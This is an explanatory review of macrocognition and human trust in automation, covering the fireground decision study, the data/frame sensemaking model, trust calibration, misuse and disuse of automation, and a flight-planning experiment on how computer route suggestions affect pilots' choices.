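# Macrocognition and human trust in automated systems

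## What macrocognition, automation and trust mean

Macrocognition is the thinking that people do in real, complex work, including making sense of events, planning and replanning, noticing that something is going wrong, and coordinating with others. Researchers have studied it in firefighters, nurses, naval officers and military planners, among others. People now do much of this work using automation, which Lee and See define in *Trust in automation* (2004) as technology that selects data, transforms information, makes decisions or controls processes. Autopilots and AI agents that write and run software both fit this definition. People who work this way have to understand both the job and the automation, and decide how much to trust the automation.

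Before dawn on 14 May 2026, a small medical plane crashed into a mountainside while trying to land near Ruidoso, New Mexico, killing four people. The military was jamming GPS signals in the area at the time, and the plane's GPS malfunctioned. The pilots had received a warning to expect this. Funk (2026), in *Military jamming disrupted a medical plane's GPS system before it crashed*, reported these findings from the US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report. Funk also cited experts who said the pilots should have been able to land safely with ground-based navigation aids or by eye. The investigators will not identify a cause until their final report, which they expect to finish in 2027, so it is too early to blame the GPS or the way the crew used it.

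A crew flying at night through GPS jamming has to work out where the aircraft and the ground are, and at the same time whether the position on the screen is good enough to fly by. The answers depend on each other. A crew normally learns its position from the GPS, but to judge the GPS it needs some independent idea of its position, such as from a radio beacon or the lights of a town. Research on macrocognition developed around questions like the first, which are about the world, and research on trust in automation developed around questions like the second, which are about the machine.

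### Cognition at work and in the laboratory

Macrocognition is usually defined as "the study of the role of cognition in realistic tasks", a definition that Pietro Cacciabue and Erik Hollnagel gave in 1995 and Hutton quotes in *Macrocognitive Models of Expertise* (2019). It rarely deals with what happens entirely inside the head, and it focuses more on performance under actual working conditions than on controlled experiments. Klein, Ross and colleagues give a practical reason for studying it in *Macrocognition* (2003), which is that engineers who build on a mistaken view of how people think can end up with systems that make performance worse.

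Macrocognition contrasts with "microcognition", these researchers' name for the basic processes, such as attention and memory, that psychologists usually study in the laboratory. A typical participant there is a student with an unfamiliar task, perhaps choosing between gambles or solving a puzzle about moving discs between pegs. Unfamiliar tasks are useful to experimenters because everyone starts with about the same experience. But they also exclude the expertise that a fire chief mainly relies on at a fire. Work also differs from the laboratory because people often have too much data and too little time, goals are vague or in conflict, mistakes have serious consequences, and nobody controls more than a few of the variables.

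Klein, Hoffman and Militello (2016), in *Naturalistic Decision Making + Macrocognition*, give a short list of the main functions. Applied to a crew in a jamming area, they look like this:

- Sensemaking is the deliberate effort to understand events, usually after a surprise, such as an aircraft symbol that jumps across the map.
- Detecting problems comes earlier, when the crew first notices that the symbol and the view outside do not match.
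- Planning includes replanning: another approach, another airport.
- Deciding means committing to one of these.
- Managing attention matters because somebody still has to fly the aircraft while somebody works on the fault.
- Managing uncertainty and risk might mean climbing to a safe height before doing anything else.
- Coordinating, with each other and with controllers, depends on common ground, the knowledge and assumptions that the parties share and must keep up to date.

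Hutton warns that no such list is complete, and researchers keep revising theirs. Some functions have their own models, such as the data/frame model of sensemaking and "flexecution", Gary Klein's term for revising both a plan and its goals while carrying it out.

Macrocognition also has a second, narrower meaning. Michael Letsky, Norman Warner, Stephen Fiore and others, working in a US Navy research programme, used the word for the way teams build new knowledge while solving a one-off problem together. In their scheme, some mental processes are internalized, and researchers can measure these only indirectly, for instance by having people think aloud or by recording pupil size. Others are externalized in speech, writing or gesture. Hutchins and Kendall (2010), in *Analysis of Team Communications to Understand Cognitive Processes used during Team Collaboration*, used the scheme to code real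 messages, including those between US aviation and air defence staff on 11 September 2001. They coded a request for imagery of a location as individual information gathering, and a proposal to destroy local roads as team solution option generation. The teams they studied made decisions throughout the event rather than working towards one final choice. Cacciabue and Hollnagel's sense of the word is wider because it also covers one person alone at a console.

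### The fireground study

The best-known macrocognitive model came from research for the US Army, which wanted to know how commanders make good decisions with little time and poor information. Battles are hard to observe, so the researchers went to fire departments. Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988), in *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, interviewed 26 officers, who averaged 23 years in the job, about 32 unusual incidents. In each interview, which took about two hours, the officer first told the whole story without interruption. The interviewers then built a timeline with him and went through it again, asking at each step what he had seen, what else he could have done and why he did what he did. They identified 156 decision points, which they defined as moments when the officer could have acted differently. By the officers' estimates, 78% of these decisions took less than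 a minute.

The researchers had expected to hear about difficult choices between options. They heard about hardly any.

| How the officer settled the decision point | All incidents (156) | Oil pumping station fire (22) | Other incidents (134) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched the situation to past experience | 127 (81%) | 10 (45%) | 117 (87%) |
| Compared options | 18 (12%) | 8 (36%) | 10 (7%) |
| Constructed a new option | 11 (7%) | 4 (18%) | 7 (5%) |

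Officers who had been to hundreds of house fires usually matched a new one to a general type, which came with a standard way of proceeding. Only three decisions relied on a specific memory. In one, a commander saw a billboard on the roof of a burning apartment building, remembered another billboard that had collapsed, and had the crowd move back.

The pumping station fire belongs in its own column. It burned for almost a week, the local firefighters had never dealt with anything like it, and they made many of their decisions in consultation, some over several hours. Nearly half of the comparisons in the study come from this fire. That fits the researchers' explanation well, because people without relevant experience have nothing to match the situation to.

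The team built the recognition-primed decision model from these interviews, and later versions divide it into three variants. In the simplest, the person recognises the situation as typical and does what usually works. In the second, something does not fit, so the person stops to diagnose the situation. In the third, the situation is clear but the obvious action looks doubtful, so the person imagines how it would play out, adjusts it if necessary, and switches to another only if it would fail. People following the model consider options one at a time and take the first that is good enough. The model therefore includes analysis, though some readers take it for pure gut feeling.

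A mismatch can be as informative as a match. One officer led his crew into a house and sprayed water at what seemed to be the seat of the fire, at the back. The water did not have the effect he expected, and the house was getting very hot and strangely quiet. He had no idea why, but he ordered everyone out, and within a minute the floor collapsed because the real fire was in the basement. He attributed his decision to a sixth sense. Klein and colleagues think the cue was a pattern of heat, sound and water that did not fit together.

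The 80% figure could be too high or too low. The officers seldom felt that they had decided anything, and when the interviewers asked for alternatives, they could usually name none. The interviewers then asked what a novice might be foolish enough to consider, and sometimes had to suggest the options themselves. Counting such moments as decisions probably raises the share settled by recognition. But the interviewers also asked first for signs of deliberate comparison and turned to other explanations only when they found none, which lowers it. Coding an incident took between three and seven hours, and the team did not formally check whether two coders would agree. They also did not score the decisions as right or wrong, so the study is good evidence of how experienced commanders decide but much weaker evidence of how well they do it. Hutton cites later work, in naval command and elsewhere,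 in which experienced people also acted without comparing options. He adds that the model may not hold in truly novel situations, though experts often find something workable even there.

These interviews belong to cognitive task analysis, a family of methods for studying the mental demands of a job. Hutton describes five sources that researchers combine. They read the manuals and procedures, watch people at work, ask them to think aloud while working, interview them about their toughest cases, and draw up models of the work for practitioners to correct. Each source provides information the others miss. For example, a commander can learn from a manual to leave when the roof is about to collapse, but recognizing that moment takes skill, and researchers need to interview commanders about real incidents to learn which cues they use.

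### What counts as a macrocognitive model

Hutton, a practitioner in the field, concedes its main weakness, the lack of agreed criteria for what counts as a macrocognitive model. He separates weak models, which trace after the fact how inputs led to a decision and predict little, from strong ones, which treat thinking as a continuous loop between a person and their surroundings. This distinction helps to rank models but does not settle which ones count as macrocognitive.

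Laurent and Bianchi (2016), in *Macrocognition through the Multiscale Enaction Model (MEM) Lens*, object to the division between large-scale and small-scale cognition. They argue that macrocognition researchers treat complexity and change as properties of the large scale and the small scale as a set of fixed building blocks, when the small scale is also complex and each scale influences the other. For example, the surrounding temperature can affect what a consumer chooses in a real lottery, and a family's socioeconomic position can affect how large an object looks in a laboratory test.

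The usual reply is that the two kinds of description complement each other. The most common example is recognition-primed decision making. In 2003, Klein and colleagues broke it down into three rules of thumb that laboratory psychologists already knew well: judging by what comes easily to mind, judging by resemblance to a type, and imagining how events would play out. Several decades of experiments on these rules had not led anyone to discover how fire commanders decide. Researchers learned that through fieldwork, although the laboratory work helps to explain it.

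This is a good argument for fieldwork, but it leaves the criteria as vague as before. The field does not hold to it consistently either. Hutton also reports an emerging definition of macrocognition that includes the claim that information-processing models give an "incomplete and incorrect" understanding of cognitive work. It is harder to see how a model could complement another if it is incorrect and not just incomplete.

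### Trust, reliance and calibration

Trust concerns whether the machine is fit to use. Lee and See define it as the attitude that an agent, whether a person or a machine, will help achieve someone's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Trust is therefore relevant only when something a person wants depends on the machine.

Lee and See define trust as an attitude, whereas other researchers have defined it as a willingness to make oneself vulnerable, or even as the state of being vulnerable. They borrow a chain from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. In this chain, trust is an attitude and reliance is a behaviour, such as accepting a machine's advice or leaving it in control. People often have one without the other. An operator may trust a system but have no time to switch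 it on, or may find it more trouble than it is worth. A pilot who leaves the autopilot engaged may trust it, or may be too busy to take over.

Calibration is the match between a person's trust and what the machine can do. Overtrust is trust that exceeds the machine's capabilities, and distrust is trust that falls short of them. Lee and See add two finer measures, resolution and specificity. Resolution is how closely trust follows differences in capability. It is poor when a machine gets much worse and the person trusts it only slightly less. Specificity is how closely trust attaches to a particular function or moment, which is useful when GPS is jammed. A pilot whose GPS has been accurate for years is right to trust it on most nights, but should trust it much less inside a jamming area. The barometric altimeter does not use GPS, so it deserves the same trust as before.

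People can base their trust in a machine on what it has done so far (its performance), how it works (its process) and what its designers built it for (its purpose). Knowing about one helps them make guesses about another. For example, a pilot who knows that GPS depends on radio signals from satellites can conclude from a jamming warning that the displayed position may soon be wrong, while a pilot who knows only that GPS has always worked has to wait for an error to appear.

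### Misuse and disuse

Parasuraman and Riley (1997) supplied the standard terms for relying on automation too much or too little. Misuse is overreliance, which can lead people to monitor the automation badly or make biased decisions. Disuse is the neglect or underuse of automation that could have helped. Lee and See give two accidents as examples of misuse. The pilots of an Airbus A320 trusted the autopilot and did not take over even as it flew the aircraft into a crash. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene when the automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course until it ran aground. Lee and See's example of disuse is paper mills where some operators rejected the automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit.

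Parasuraman and Riley argue that false alarms are a common cause of disuse, and that designers often produce them by ignoring how rare the dangerous condition is. Suppose an alarm catches 99% of real faults and goes off in 1% of checks where there is no fault, and that one check in 10,000 involves a real fault. In a million checks, the alarm will catch 99 of the 100 faults and go off falsely about 10,000 times. An operator who hears roughly a hundred false alarms for every true one will understandably soon stop responding.

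Parasuraman and Riley also use the term "abuse" to describe designers and managers automating functions without due regard for the effect on human performance. The operator is then left with whatever tasks the automation doesn't do. Abuse can lead to misuse and disuse, so some apparent operator errors start with design decisions made years earlier.

Trust, workload and risk all affect whether people use automation, but Parasuraman and Riley consider that use difficult to predict because the factors interact and individuals differ so much.

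### When full understanding is impractical

Trust matters mainly because operators cannot check everything a machine does. Lee and See make the same point about organisations. When work is stable and procedures cover most situations, people face little uncertainty and have little need for trust. Trust becomes important when they can no longer directly observe what others are doing, because it then replaces supervision and lets them make choices without working everything out.

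Trust guides people's reliance on automation most when the automation is too complex for them to understand fully in practice and the situation calls for adaptation that no procedure can guide. Macrocognition researchers look for situations that require such adaptation when they choose what to study, and modern automation is increasingly too complex for its users to understand fully.

"Impractical" is a matter of degree, though. A crew on a night approach can't inspect the calculations inside a GPS receiver, but it may be able to tune in a ground station and compare the two positions. When this check is quick, the crew needs less trust, and it learns something about how much trust the receiver deserves.

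## How people make sense of a situation through a machine

A crew that tunes in a ground station to check its GPS is testing an explanation of what the screen shows. The best-known account of how people find, test and replace such explanations is the data/frame model of sensemaking, which grew out of the diagnostic variant of recognition-primed decision making. In *FOCUS*, a report for the US Army, Sieck, Klein and colleagues (2007) define sensemaking as fitting data into a frame while fitting a frame around the data. A frame is an explanatory structure, such as a story, a map or a mental model, that accounts for data and guides the search for more. Data are signals of events that a person has picked out and interpreted.

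### From a first frame to a new one

A weather forecaster on a night shift sees most of her region only through instruments. The chart shows high pressure and the satellite image shows clear sky, so she concludes that the night will be quiet and dry. Sieck and colleagues call such facts anchors, and think people use at most three or four to arrive at a frame.

She then elaborates the frame. A quiet, dry night implies other things she can check, so she looks at the wind, finds it has dropped, and adds fog in the valleys by morning. The radar screen is empty, as it should be on a dry night.

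At midnight a strong echo appears on the radar 60 kilometres to the west. Surprised, the forecaster starts to question her frame, which is that the night will be quiet. She can also question the data, because a radar echo does not always mean rain.

She may instead preserve the frame by explaining the echo away. People play down contrary data or find a reason to discount them, and Sieck and colleagues call these arguments "knowledge shields". Each one can make the next error easier, as when lost drivers match one landmark after another to the wrong road. But preserving a frame is a mistake only if the frame is wrong, so a forecaster who dismisses a false echo is right to do so.

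Comparing frames means considering two or more explanations and looking for data that would distinguish them. Reframing means replacing the old explanation. The person finds new anchors, returns to data she had discarded, and may change her goals. A damp reading from a hill station, which the forecaster ignored at ten o'clock, may now be important, and her concern shifts from fog to flooding. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) gives an example from a wildfire. The firefighters who died kept their equipment and tried conventional techniques, while their foreman dropped his tools and lit another fire, which made a safe place for him as the main fire passed.

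People move between these activities in no fixed order. According to Hutton, they stop when the data and the frame fit each other and no anomalies remain. So a good fit can end the search even when the frame is false. And if the radar fails but still shows a believable picture, the forecaster sees nothing surprising to prompt a search.

The frame people use to explain a situation partly determines what they count as data. Hutton therefore objects to the phrase "connecting the dots", which implies that the data come first and the explanation second. A forecaster expecting a dry night treats a faint speckle around the radar as noise, but an ornithologist counting migrating birds treats it as data. The frame can't come before all the data, though, because people infer it from a few anchors. They work out what would best explain what they have noticed, and then notice more. Klein, Moon and Hoffman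 (2006), in *Making Sense of Sensemaking 2*, accept that people need a starting viewpoint, "however minimal", but data can change it almost at once.

Automation filters information before the operator sees it. Weather radar software, for example, typically removes echoes it classifies as coming from the ground, so the forecaster works with the echoes that remain. If the software also removes echoes from real rain, she may never find out.

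### One echo, two explanations

The forecaster with the unexpected echo has one frame for the weather, that it is quiet, and another for the radar, that it is accurate. The echo contradicts the two taken together, so she can either keep her forecast and decide the radar is wrong, or keep trusting the radar and change her forecast.

When a weather radar shows heavy rain that nobody predicted, a storm may have formed, or the radar may be detecting hills. On calm, clear nights, the air near the ground often cools below the temperature of the air above it, which can bend the radar beam down until it hits the ground. Hills then look much like heavy rain on the screen.

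| | A storm has formed | The beam is hitting the ground |
|---|---|---|
| Most telling detail | The echo is strong | The echo has not moved in half an hour |
| Trust in the radar | As high as before, or higher, since it caught a storm the forecast missed | Low for the lowest beam tonight, unchanged for the higher beams |
| Next action | Warn the district and track the storm | Hold the warning and look at the higher beams |
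| What would count against it | Nothing in the higher beams and no cloud on the satellite image | An echo several kilometres tall, or reports of lightning |

The table shows trust as a result of the frame, but trust also influences which frame the forecaster tries first. If she has always found the radar reliable, she will probably think of a storm, and if it has misled her twice this month, she will probably think of hills. Either habit can reinforce itself. For example, if she dismisses the echo without checking, she won't find out whether she was right.

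She needs a check that does not share the suspected fault. The higher beams can help her test for a bent beam because they pass well above the hills. They are much less useful for detecting a failing receiver, which would affect every beam, so for that she needs the satellite or a phone call to somebody on the spot. Both explanations can also be true, with a real storm behind a patch of false echo. She may have to act before she knows. A needless warning usually does less harm than a missed flood, so it can make sense to issue one even while she thinks hills are the more likely explanation.

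### Mental models of a machine whose workings are hidden

The forecaster has to know something about how radar works to think of the bent beam. A mental model is a person's internal picture of how a system works, which lets them explain what it does and predict what it will do next. Sieck and colleagues argue that even experts can't realistically have complete models of complex systems. Instead, people have fragments, such as a rule of thumb or a single link between cause and effect, and assemble them as the situation requires.

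When a machine's workings are hidden, its users build these fragments from what they see it do. Suppose a forecaster does not know that a radar beam can bend, but has noticed false echoes on several cold nights. She may conclude that the radar is unreliable in the cold. This rule works quite well until she ignores the echoes from a real winter storm. It also fails on a mild night when the air is layered in the same way, because she has no reason to suspect that the echoes are false.

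*The Dynamics of Trust in Cyberdomains* (Hoffman, Lee and colleagues, 2009) states three "laws" about how people make sense of a situation through a machine. All three concern the work system, meaning the people, machines, procedures and organisation that together do a job.

According to the Cognitive Vacuum Law, workers "develop mental models of the macrocognitive work system, including the technology". The name refers to how people come up with explanations even when they lack information. The resulting models are usually incomplete and partly wrong about what the designer intended.

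Mr. Weasley's Law is that workers develop both unjustified trust and unjustified mistrust in a technology, and in the work system as a whole, when they can't see what governs the technology's activity. The law is named after a fictional wizard who warns his daughter not to trust anything that thinks for itself if she can't see where its brain is. Novices who assume that computers are infallible trust them without justification. Experienced people can become jaded, like the weather forecasters who answered "Never!" when researchers asked whether they trusted their technology.

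The Law of Surrogate Systems is that work systems "embody the stances, agendas, and goals of the designers". The radar's ground filter is an example. Its designer decided how much real rain the filter could remove along with the false echoes, and that decision affects what every forecaster sees on the screen. If the designer wanted a clean picture, a forecaster looking for early signs of a storm can misjudge the filter even when it works as intended.

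"Law" is a strong word for these statements, because Hoffman and colleagues do not report a test of any of the three. They do connect the laws to earlier findings, above all that people trust automation more appropriately when they can learn what it does, why it does it and what its designer intended. The laws also differ in how testable they are. The Cognitive Vacuum Law is close to being true by definition, because it is hard to imagine a worker with no mental model of a machine she uses daily. The Law of Surrogate Systems is a useful reminder to consider the designer's goals when a machine behaves strangely, but it does not predict which of those goals will cause trouble.

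Mr. Weasley's Law comes closest to a scientific hypothesis. A researcher could hide a machine's workings from some users, reveal them to others, and see whose trust better matches the machine's performance. But as worded, the law covers both too much trust and too little, without specifying how large the errors should be, so only well-calibrated trust in an opaque machine would count against it. Such trust surely exists. Many people have a fairly good idea of when their car will start on a cold morning without knowing much about batteries. A track record can be enough while conditions stay the same, and knowing how the machine works matters most when conditions change, such as when a pilot enters an area of GPS jamming. The law is therefore more believable as a generalisation about machines in changing conditions than about all machines.

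Hoffman and colleagues point out that people can sometimes observe an automated system's performance only while they are relying on it. An operator who switches the system off after a bad week may therefore keep her low opinion of it even if software updates improve it.

### The evidence for the model

Sieck and colleagues built the data/frame model over three years, partly from work with US Army information-operations officers, who try to influence what people in a conflict area believe and do. In the first year, six experts and six novices read reports from scenarios based on real peacekeeping incidents in Bosnia. They received the 11 to 17 reports in each scenario one at a time, with several storylines and some irrelevant messages mixed together. In one scenario, a sewage problem in a refugee camp led to a cholera outbreak that spread to another camp.

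Everyone looked for connections, even between the irrelevant messages. Experts found more connections, and novices more often treated important signals as noise. Both groups drew the same kinds of inference, such as from causes to effects and from effects to causes. These findings are the main source of the claim that experts have more frames but use the same process as everyone else. In a training exercise about an ambush, Phillips likewise attributed the trainees' improvement to richer fragments of a mental model, which gave them a better starting frame.

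The team also collected 14 accounts of people getting lost while driving and finding their way again. In the second year it interviewed more officers and reviewed older interviews with fire commanders, nurses in neonatal intensive care, naval combat teams and infantry leaders. These cases helped expand the model from four activities to six, by the team's count. They show that the model can describe sensemaking in quite different jobs, but they are weaker as a test of it, because the researchers were revising the model to fit the cases as they went and the lost drivers were volunteers from their own company.

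In the third year, the researchers made a more direct comparison by recoding the Bosnia transcripts of 11 officers, five of them experts, and counting how much of the officers' sensemaking went into each activity.

| | Elaborating | Questioning | Comparing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 61% | 37% | 2% |
| Experts | 64% | 32% | 5% |

The difference is not statistically significant, but a study of 11 people could easily miss a fairly large difference. The data were also too coarse to assess the other activities in the model. The coders never used their category for noticing an anomaly, which is a problem for a model that relies heavily on anomalies.

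Another experiment suggests that the claim of an identical process is too simple. Sixty people read about a real incident in Kosovo, where US forces had been escorting a bus that took Serb students to college. As the forces withdrew the escorts, ridership fell from between 60 and 80 students a day to 10, because the students' mothers had stopped them from travelling. Of the 17 participants with field experience, 5 asked why the students had stopped riding, compared with 3 of the other 43. The numbers were the same for asking whether somebody else was making the decision. Only three of the 60 participants thought of the family, so the experienced officers were asking better questions rather than simply remembering the answer.

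Novices and experts may well go through the same broad activities, but experts seem to do at least one of them better. In the Bosnia scenarios, experts were also more likely to doubt the quality of the data, while novices tended to take the reports at face value. An operator deciding whether to believe a screen needs this habit of questioning data. However, none of these scenarios tested the habit on a machine, because the participants were interpreting written reports about people.

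### Later tests and extensions

Hutton concedes that researchers have made only limited attempts to validate the model since the original work. *Relationships Between Pilots' Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance* (Chen, Landman and colleagues, 2026) indirectly tested one of its implications. If surprise sets off reframing, and reframing takes mental effort, surprised people should have less attention to spare. Twenty-six professional pilots each flew eight scenarios in a moving simulator. In one, a bird struck a sensor and set off a false stall warning, and in another the main flight display went black. As they flew, the pilots listened to spoken digits and clicked a button once for odd numbers and twice for even ones.

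Pilots who reported being more startled responded more slowly. Reported surprise had no significant association with their speed, which counts somewhat against the prediction. But the questionnaire measured how unexpected an event was, not how hard it was to explain. A pilot can be surprised by a black screen and understand immediately that the screen has failed. A better test would use events that stay puzzling for a while.

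Startle may still affect sensemaking through stress. *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress, startle, and surprise effects in the aviation context* describes a model in which stress interferes with reframing. The stressed pilot applies a frame that comes easily to mind, perhaps from a recent flight, even though it only partly fits. A pilot who loses the old frame without finding another has nothing to guide attention, which the review calls "loss of grip". Surprise can be especially troublesome after a long stretch of automatic flight, when the pilot is not mentally prepared for it.

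Klein has since revised the model with other colleagues. In the original model, people judged plausibility mainly when they questioned a frame. Klein, Jalaeian and colleagues (2023), in *The plausibility transition model for sensemaking*, examined 23 cases of people trying to understand complex events, and concluded that plausibility also matters when people elaborate a frame or look for a new one. People build a story as a chain of states and judge whether each could have led to the next. For the forecaster, the storm story includes a step that is hard to believe, because the storm would have to go from clear sky to full strength between two sweeps of the radar. In the story about the hills, the ground cools under a clear sky, the radar beam bends, and a false echo appears, with no such gap. This explains how she could favour one frame before making any further checks. The revised model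 is based on these 23 cases, so it still needs testing on new ones.

Other researchers object that the original model places too much of sensemaking in one person's mind. Attfield, Fields and Baber, in *A Resources Model for Distributed Sensemaking*, observed a military exercise in which an analyst had to identify enemy units from intercepted radio messages. The analyst compared each message with printed tables of radios and call signs, crossing out the types that could not have sent it. The tables served as frames outside the analyst's head, and the analyst used several at once. Attfield and colleagues therefore separate general knowledge, such as what a type of radio can do, from beliefs about the case at hand. They also add people's values and goals, which the original model barely covers. Separating general knowledge from beliefs about a case is useful for automation too, because the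 forecaster can drop the belief that tonight's echo is a hill and still know that beams bend on calm nights.

Other people can also prompt a change of frame. For *The social forming of professionals' adaptive performance* (2024), Kaffka, van der Schaaf and colleagues interviewed 20 professionals and observed a shift in a Dutch intensive care unit. During the shift, a father told a nurse that his baby's dose of pain medication was well above the normal adult dose. She had not known this and stopped mid-sentence. Because the researchers coded such moments using categories from the data/frame model, the study illustrates how a remark can make someone question a frame but does not test whether the model is right.

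Sieck and colleagues wrote in 2007 that analysis tools could change the data people worked with but could not replace the sensemaking itself. That was fair for software that summarised messages or drew networks, but AI systems can now also propose explanations. *Supporting Data-Frame Dynamics in AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025) addresses the usual arrangement, in which an AI system gives its prediction and a person who disagrees has to sort out the conflict alone. It proposes that the system instead extract evidence, suggest hypotheses and score them against the evidence, while the person can correct it at each step. The person could then see whether a disagreement is about the facts, the possible explanations or the weight of the evidence. But evidence and hypotheses from the same system can share an error, so a forecaster who asks the radar's own software to explain an echo still has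 no independent check.

"The machine is wrong" can itself mean several things, and Schrills and Franke (2026), in *A Model of Integrated Information Processing in Human-AI Interaction*, offer a way to separate them. They describe the person and the machine as control loops that take in information, compare the situation with what they are aiming for, and act. The person's frame belongs to the comparison, along with their goals and methods. Cooperation can then fail in three places:

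- The person and the machine may lack enough correct information between them. Users of COVID-19 exposure apps, for instance, considered for themselves whether they had worn masks or been indoors, because the apps' risk scores left this out.
- Their goals or methods may contradict each other, as with a filter tuned for a clean picture and a forecaster looking for early signs of a storm.
- The output may be correct but of little use for deciding what to do next.

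Each calls for a different response from the operator, who might supply the missing facts, change the machine's settings or ask for a more usable answer. Schrills and Franke present the model as a conceptual framework and leave open whether its three qualities predict users' behavior better than established concepts such as trust.

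## How automated advice changes planning and replanning

Once a forecaster decides that her echo is a real storm, she and everyone she warns have to act on it. Suppose an emergency manager plans to move everyone out of a valley by six in the morning, before the river rises. At three, a crew reports that the only bridge is under water. The manager could look for another way out, which would change the plan but keep the goal. Then a doctor at the valley's nursing home points out that some residents might not survive a night on a bus, and that the upper floor is well above any recorded flood. The goal now changes too, from evacuating the valley to getting everyone above the water.

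In *Flexecution as a Paradigm for Replanning, Part 1*, Klein (2007) says that flexecution includes replacing the original goals because of what people discover along the way, as well as adapting a plan to reach the same goal.

### Goals that people discover on the way

Some goals cannot be precise at the start. Real Business' *Management by discovery* gives several reasons in its account of "wicked problems", such as fixing a healthcare system. People may not yet know enough to describe the goal fully, there may be no best solution, the people affected may want different things, and circumstances may change quickly.

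In Hutton's description of the flexecution model, some goals prompt people to act, while others stay in the background until events make them relevant. An evacuation plan seldom mentions not harming the people it moves, but that goal took priority over the deadline as soon as the doctor spoke. People can revise goals by settling for less, changing priorities, adding or dropping requirements, or adopting a new goal. They do this while carrying out the plan, since acting is often the only way to find out what is possible. Hutton contrasts flexecution with management by objectives, which assumes that planners can specify the goals in advance and that replanning changes only the methods.

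The evidence comes mainly from a small group of researchers who observed and interviewed planning teams, mostly in the military and some in emergency response. Military staff colleges have used the model in teaching, but Hutton found little independent testing of it and no rigorous evaluation of planning software based on it. A proper test would need a simulation complicated enough to disrupt people's goals. It would also need to run longer than most experiments, so that people could carry out a plan and learn from the results.

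The model would also be hard to prove wrong. If a team keeps its original goals and succeeds, a supporter can say the problem wasn't complex enough to call for flexecution. A stricter test would be whether teams that are free to revise their goals do better than teams that are not, on problems chosen in advance as ill-defined. For now, the model is a believable description of how some experienced planners work and a useful list of things planning software tends to leave out.

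### Planning software with a fixed goal

Classical planning software such as ABSTRIPS, a program from 1974, can't start until a programmer supplies the goal, the starting situation, the possible actions and the conditions for each action. ABSTRIPS then ranks the conditions by how hard they are to bring about. Smith, McCoy and colleagues, in *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, illustrate the program with the problem of getting a cup of coffee. The existence of a shop ranks highest because no action can bring it about. Having money or beans comes next, and being in the right place comes last.

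ABSTRIPS first builds an outline that satisfies only the highest-ranking conditions, then fills in the rest level by level. In the example, it starts with a plan to make coffee, finds that no shop sells grinders, then backs up and plans to buy a cup of coffee instead. The ranking saves work because it exposes dead ends early. But the program cannot change its goal from coffee to something else, such as tea.

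In a study by Hayes-Roth and Hayes-Roth, people planning errands worked on the outline and the details at the same time, and added a second errand when the first would take them near it. The study still separated planning from action, because the participants never had to run the errands. Smith and colleagues call this separation the "think then act" problem and regard it as endemic to computational planners. Their criticism was fair at the time, but AI agents now commonly act, examine the result and revise their next step. *Co-COA* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2024) treats both planning and execution as work for a person and an agent to do together. However, an agent can still revise its steps without detecting that the person's goal has changed.

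### The flight-planning experiment

Airline crews rarely fly their initial plan exactly, because storms move, airports close and passengers fall ill. They revise it with air traffic controllers and with dispatchers, the airline staff who plan flights and follow them from the ground. Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, studied how computer advice affects these revisions.

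They recruited 30 pilots from eight major airlines, with an average of 9,300 hours of commercial flying. Each pilot spent about half of a three-hour session learning a flight-planning tool. It showed routes on a map together with the current weather and a one-hour forecast, and calculated fuel, time and distance for up to four routes. The researchers randomly assigned ten pilots to each of three versions:

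- In the sketching version, the pilot clicked on one navigation point after another to draw a route, and the computer worked out the altitudes, fuel use and arrival time.
- The constraints version added a search function. The pilot could set the destination and the most turbulence and precipitation he would accept, and the computer would find the shortest route within those limits.
- The automatic version had both of these functions, and it also displayed a suggested route at the start of each case. The computer chose the route by assuming that the pilot wanted no turbulence and no precipitation at all.

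Every pilot worked through the same four cases in the same order, thinking aloud. The table shows how many of the ten pilots in each group made a particular choice, and how many worked out more than one kind of route in detail, such as a route on each side of a storm.

| | Sketching | Constraints | Automatic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1: chose the computer's northern route | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| Case 1: worked out more than one kind of route | 4 | 0 | 0 |
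| Case 2: chose the faster northern side | 6 | 9 | 10 |
| Case 2: worked out more than one kind of route | 8 | 5 | 4 |
| Case 3: chose the poor eastern route | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Case 3: worked out more than one kind of route | 5 | 3 | 9 |
| Case 4: chose the northern route | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| Case 4: worked out more than one kind of route | 6 | 5 | 9 |

The computer's help was most useful in Case 2, a flight from Oakland to Joliet, near Chicago, with a line of thunderstorms across the route. The southern storm looked smaller, which made a southern route more appealing, but the south had headwinds and the north had tailwinds. Four of the ten pilots who had to sketch their own routes went south. Their routes used about 3% more fuel and took eight minutes longer. Three pilots in the sketching group never opened the wind display. The search function took the winds into account whether or not the pilot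 checked them.

Case 1 shows how the tool could change a pilot's thinking without making his choice worse. All 30 pilots flew north of the storm, but most of those who sketched their own routes stayed further from it than the computer's route did. They had to choose each leg in turn, and at one navigation point they had to decide whether to turn towards the destination or keep going past the storm. Most zoomed in to make this choice and saw how close the shorter leg came to the forecast storm. Some then wondered aloud what would happen if the forecast was wrong. Nearly all the pilots in the other two groups looked at the computer's route on the national map, where it appeared to clear the storm comfortably, and accepted it.

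Layton and colleagues considered all of these routes reasonable. Sketching had a drawback, since two of the sketchers left the original route too late and wasted fuel. But the habit of questioning the forecast would matter more in Case 3.

### A poor suggestion

Case 3 was a flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio through scattered thunderstorms, some of which reached 43,000 feet, 10,000 feet above the aircraft's limit. The computer automatically suggested an eastern route that ran between two severe storms, which could easily have grown together, and passed very close to the forecast position of an intense storm. The software treated the forecast as certain, so it didn't account for the risk that a narrow gap would close. A pilot who relaxed the limits to allow light turbulence and precipitation got a much better western route from the computer.

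Four of the ten pilots in the automatic group chose the eastern route, compared with three in the constraints group and one in the sketching group. Nine of the ten pilots in the automatic group worked out more than one kind of route, more than in either of the other groups. This does not fit the explanation that the four trusted the computer and did not look further.

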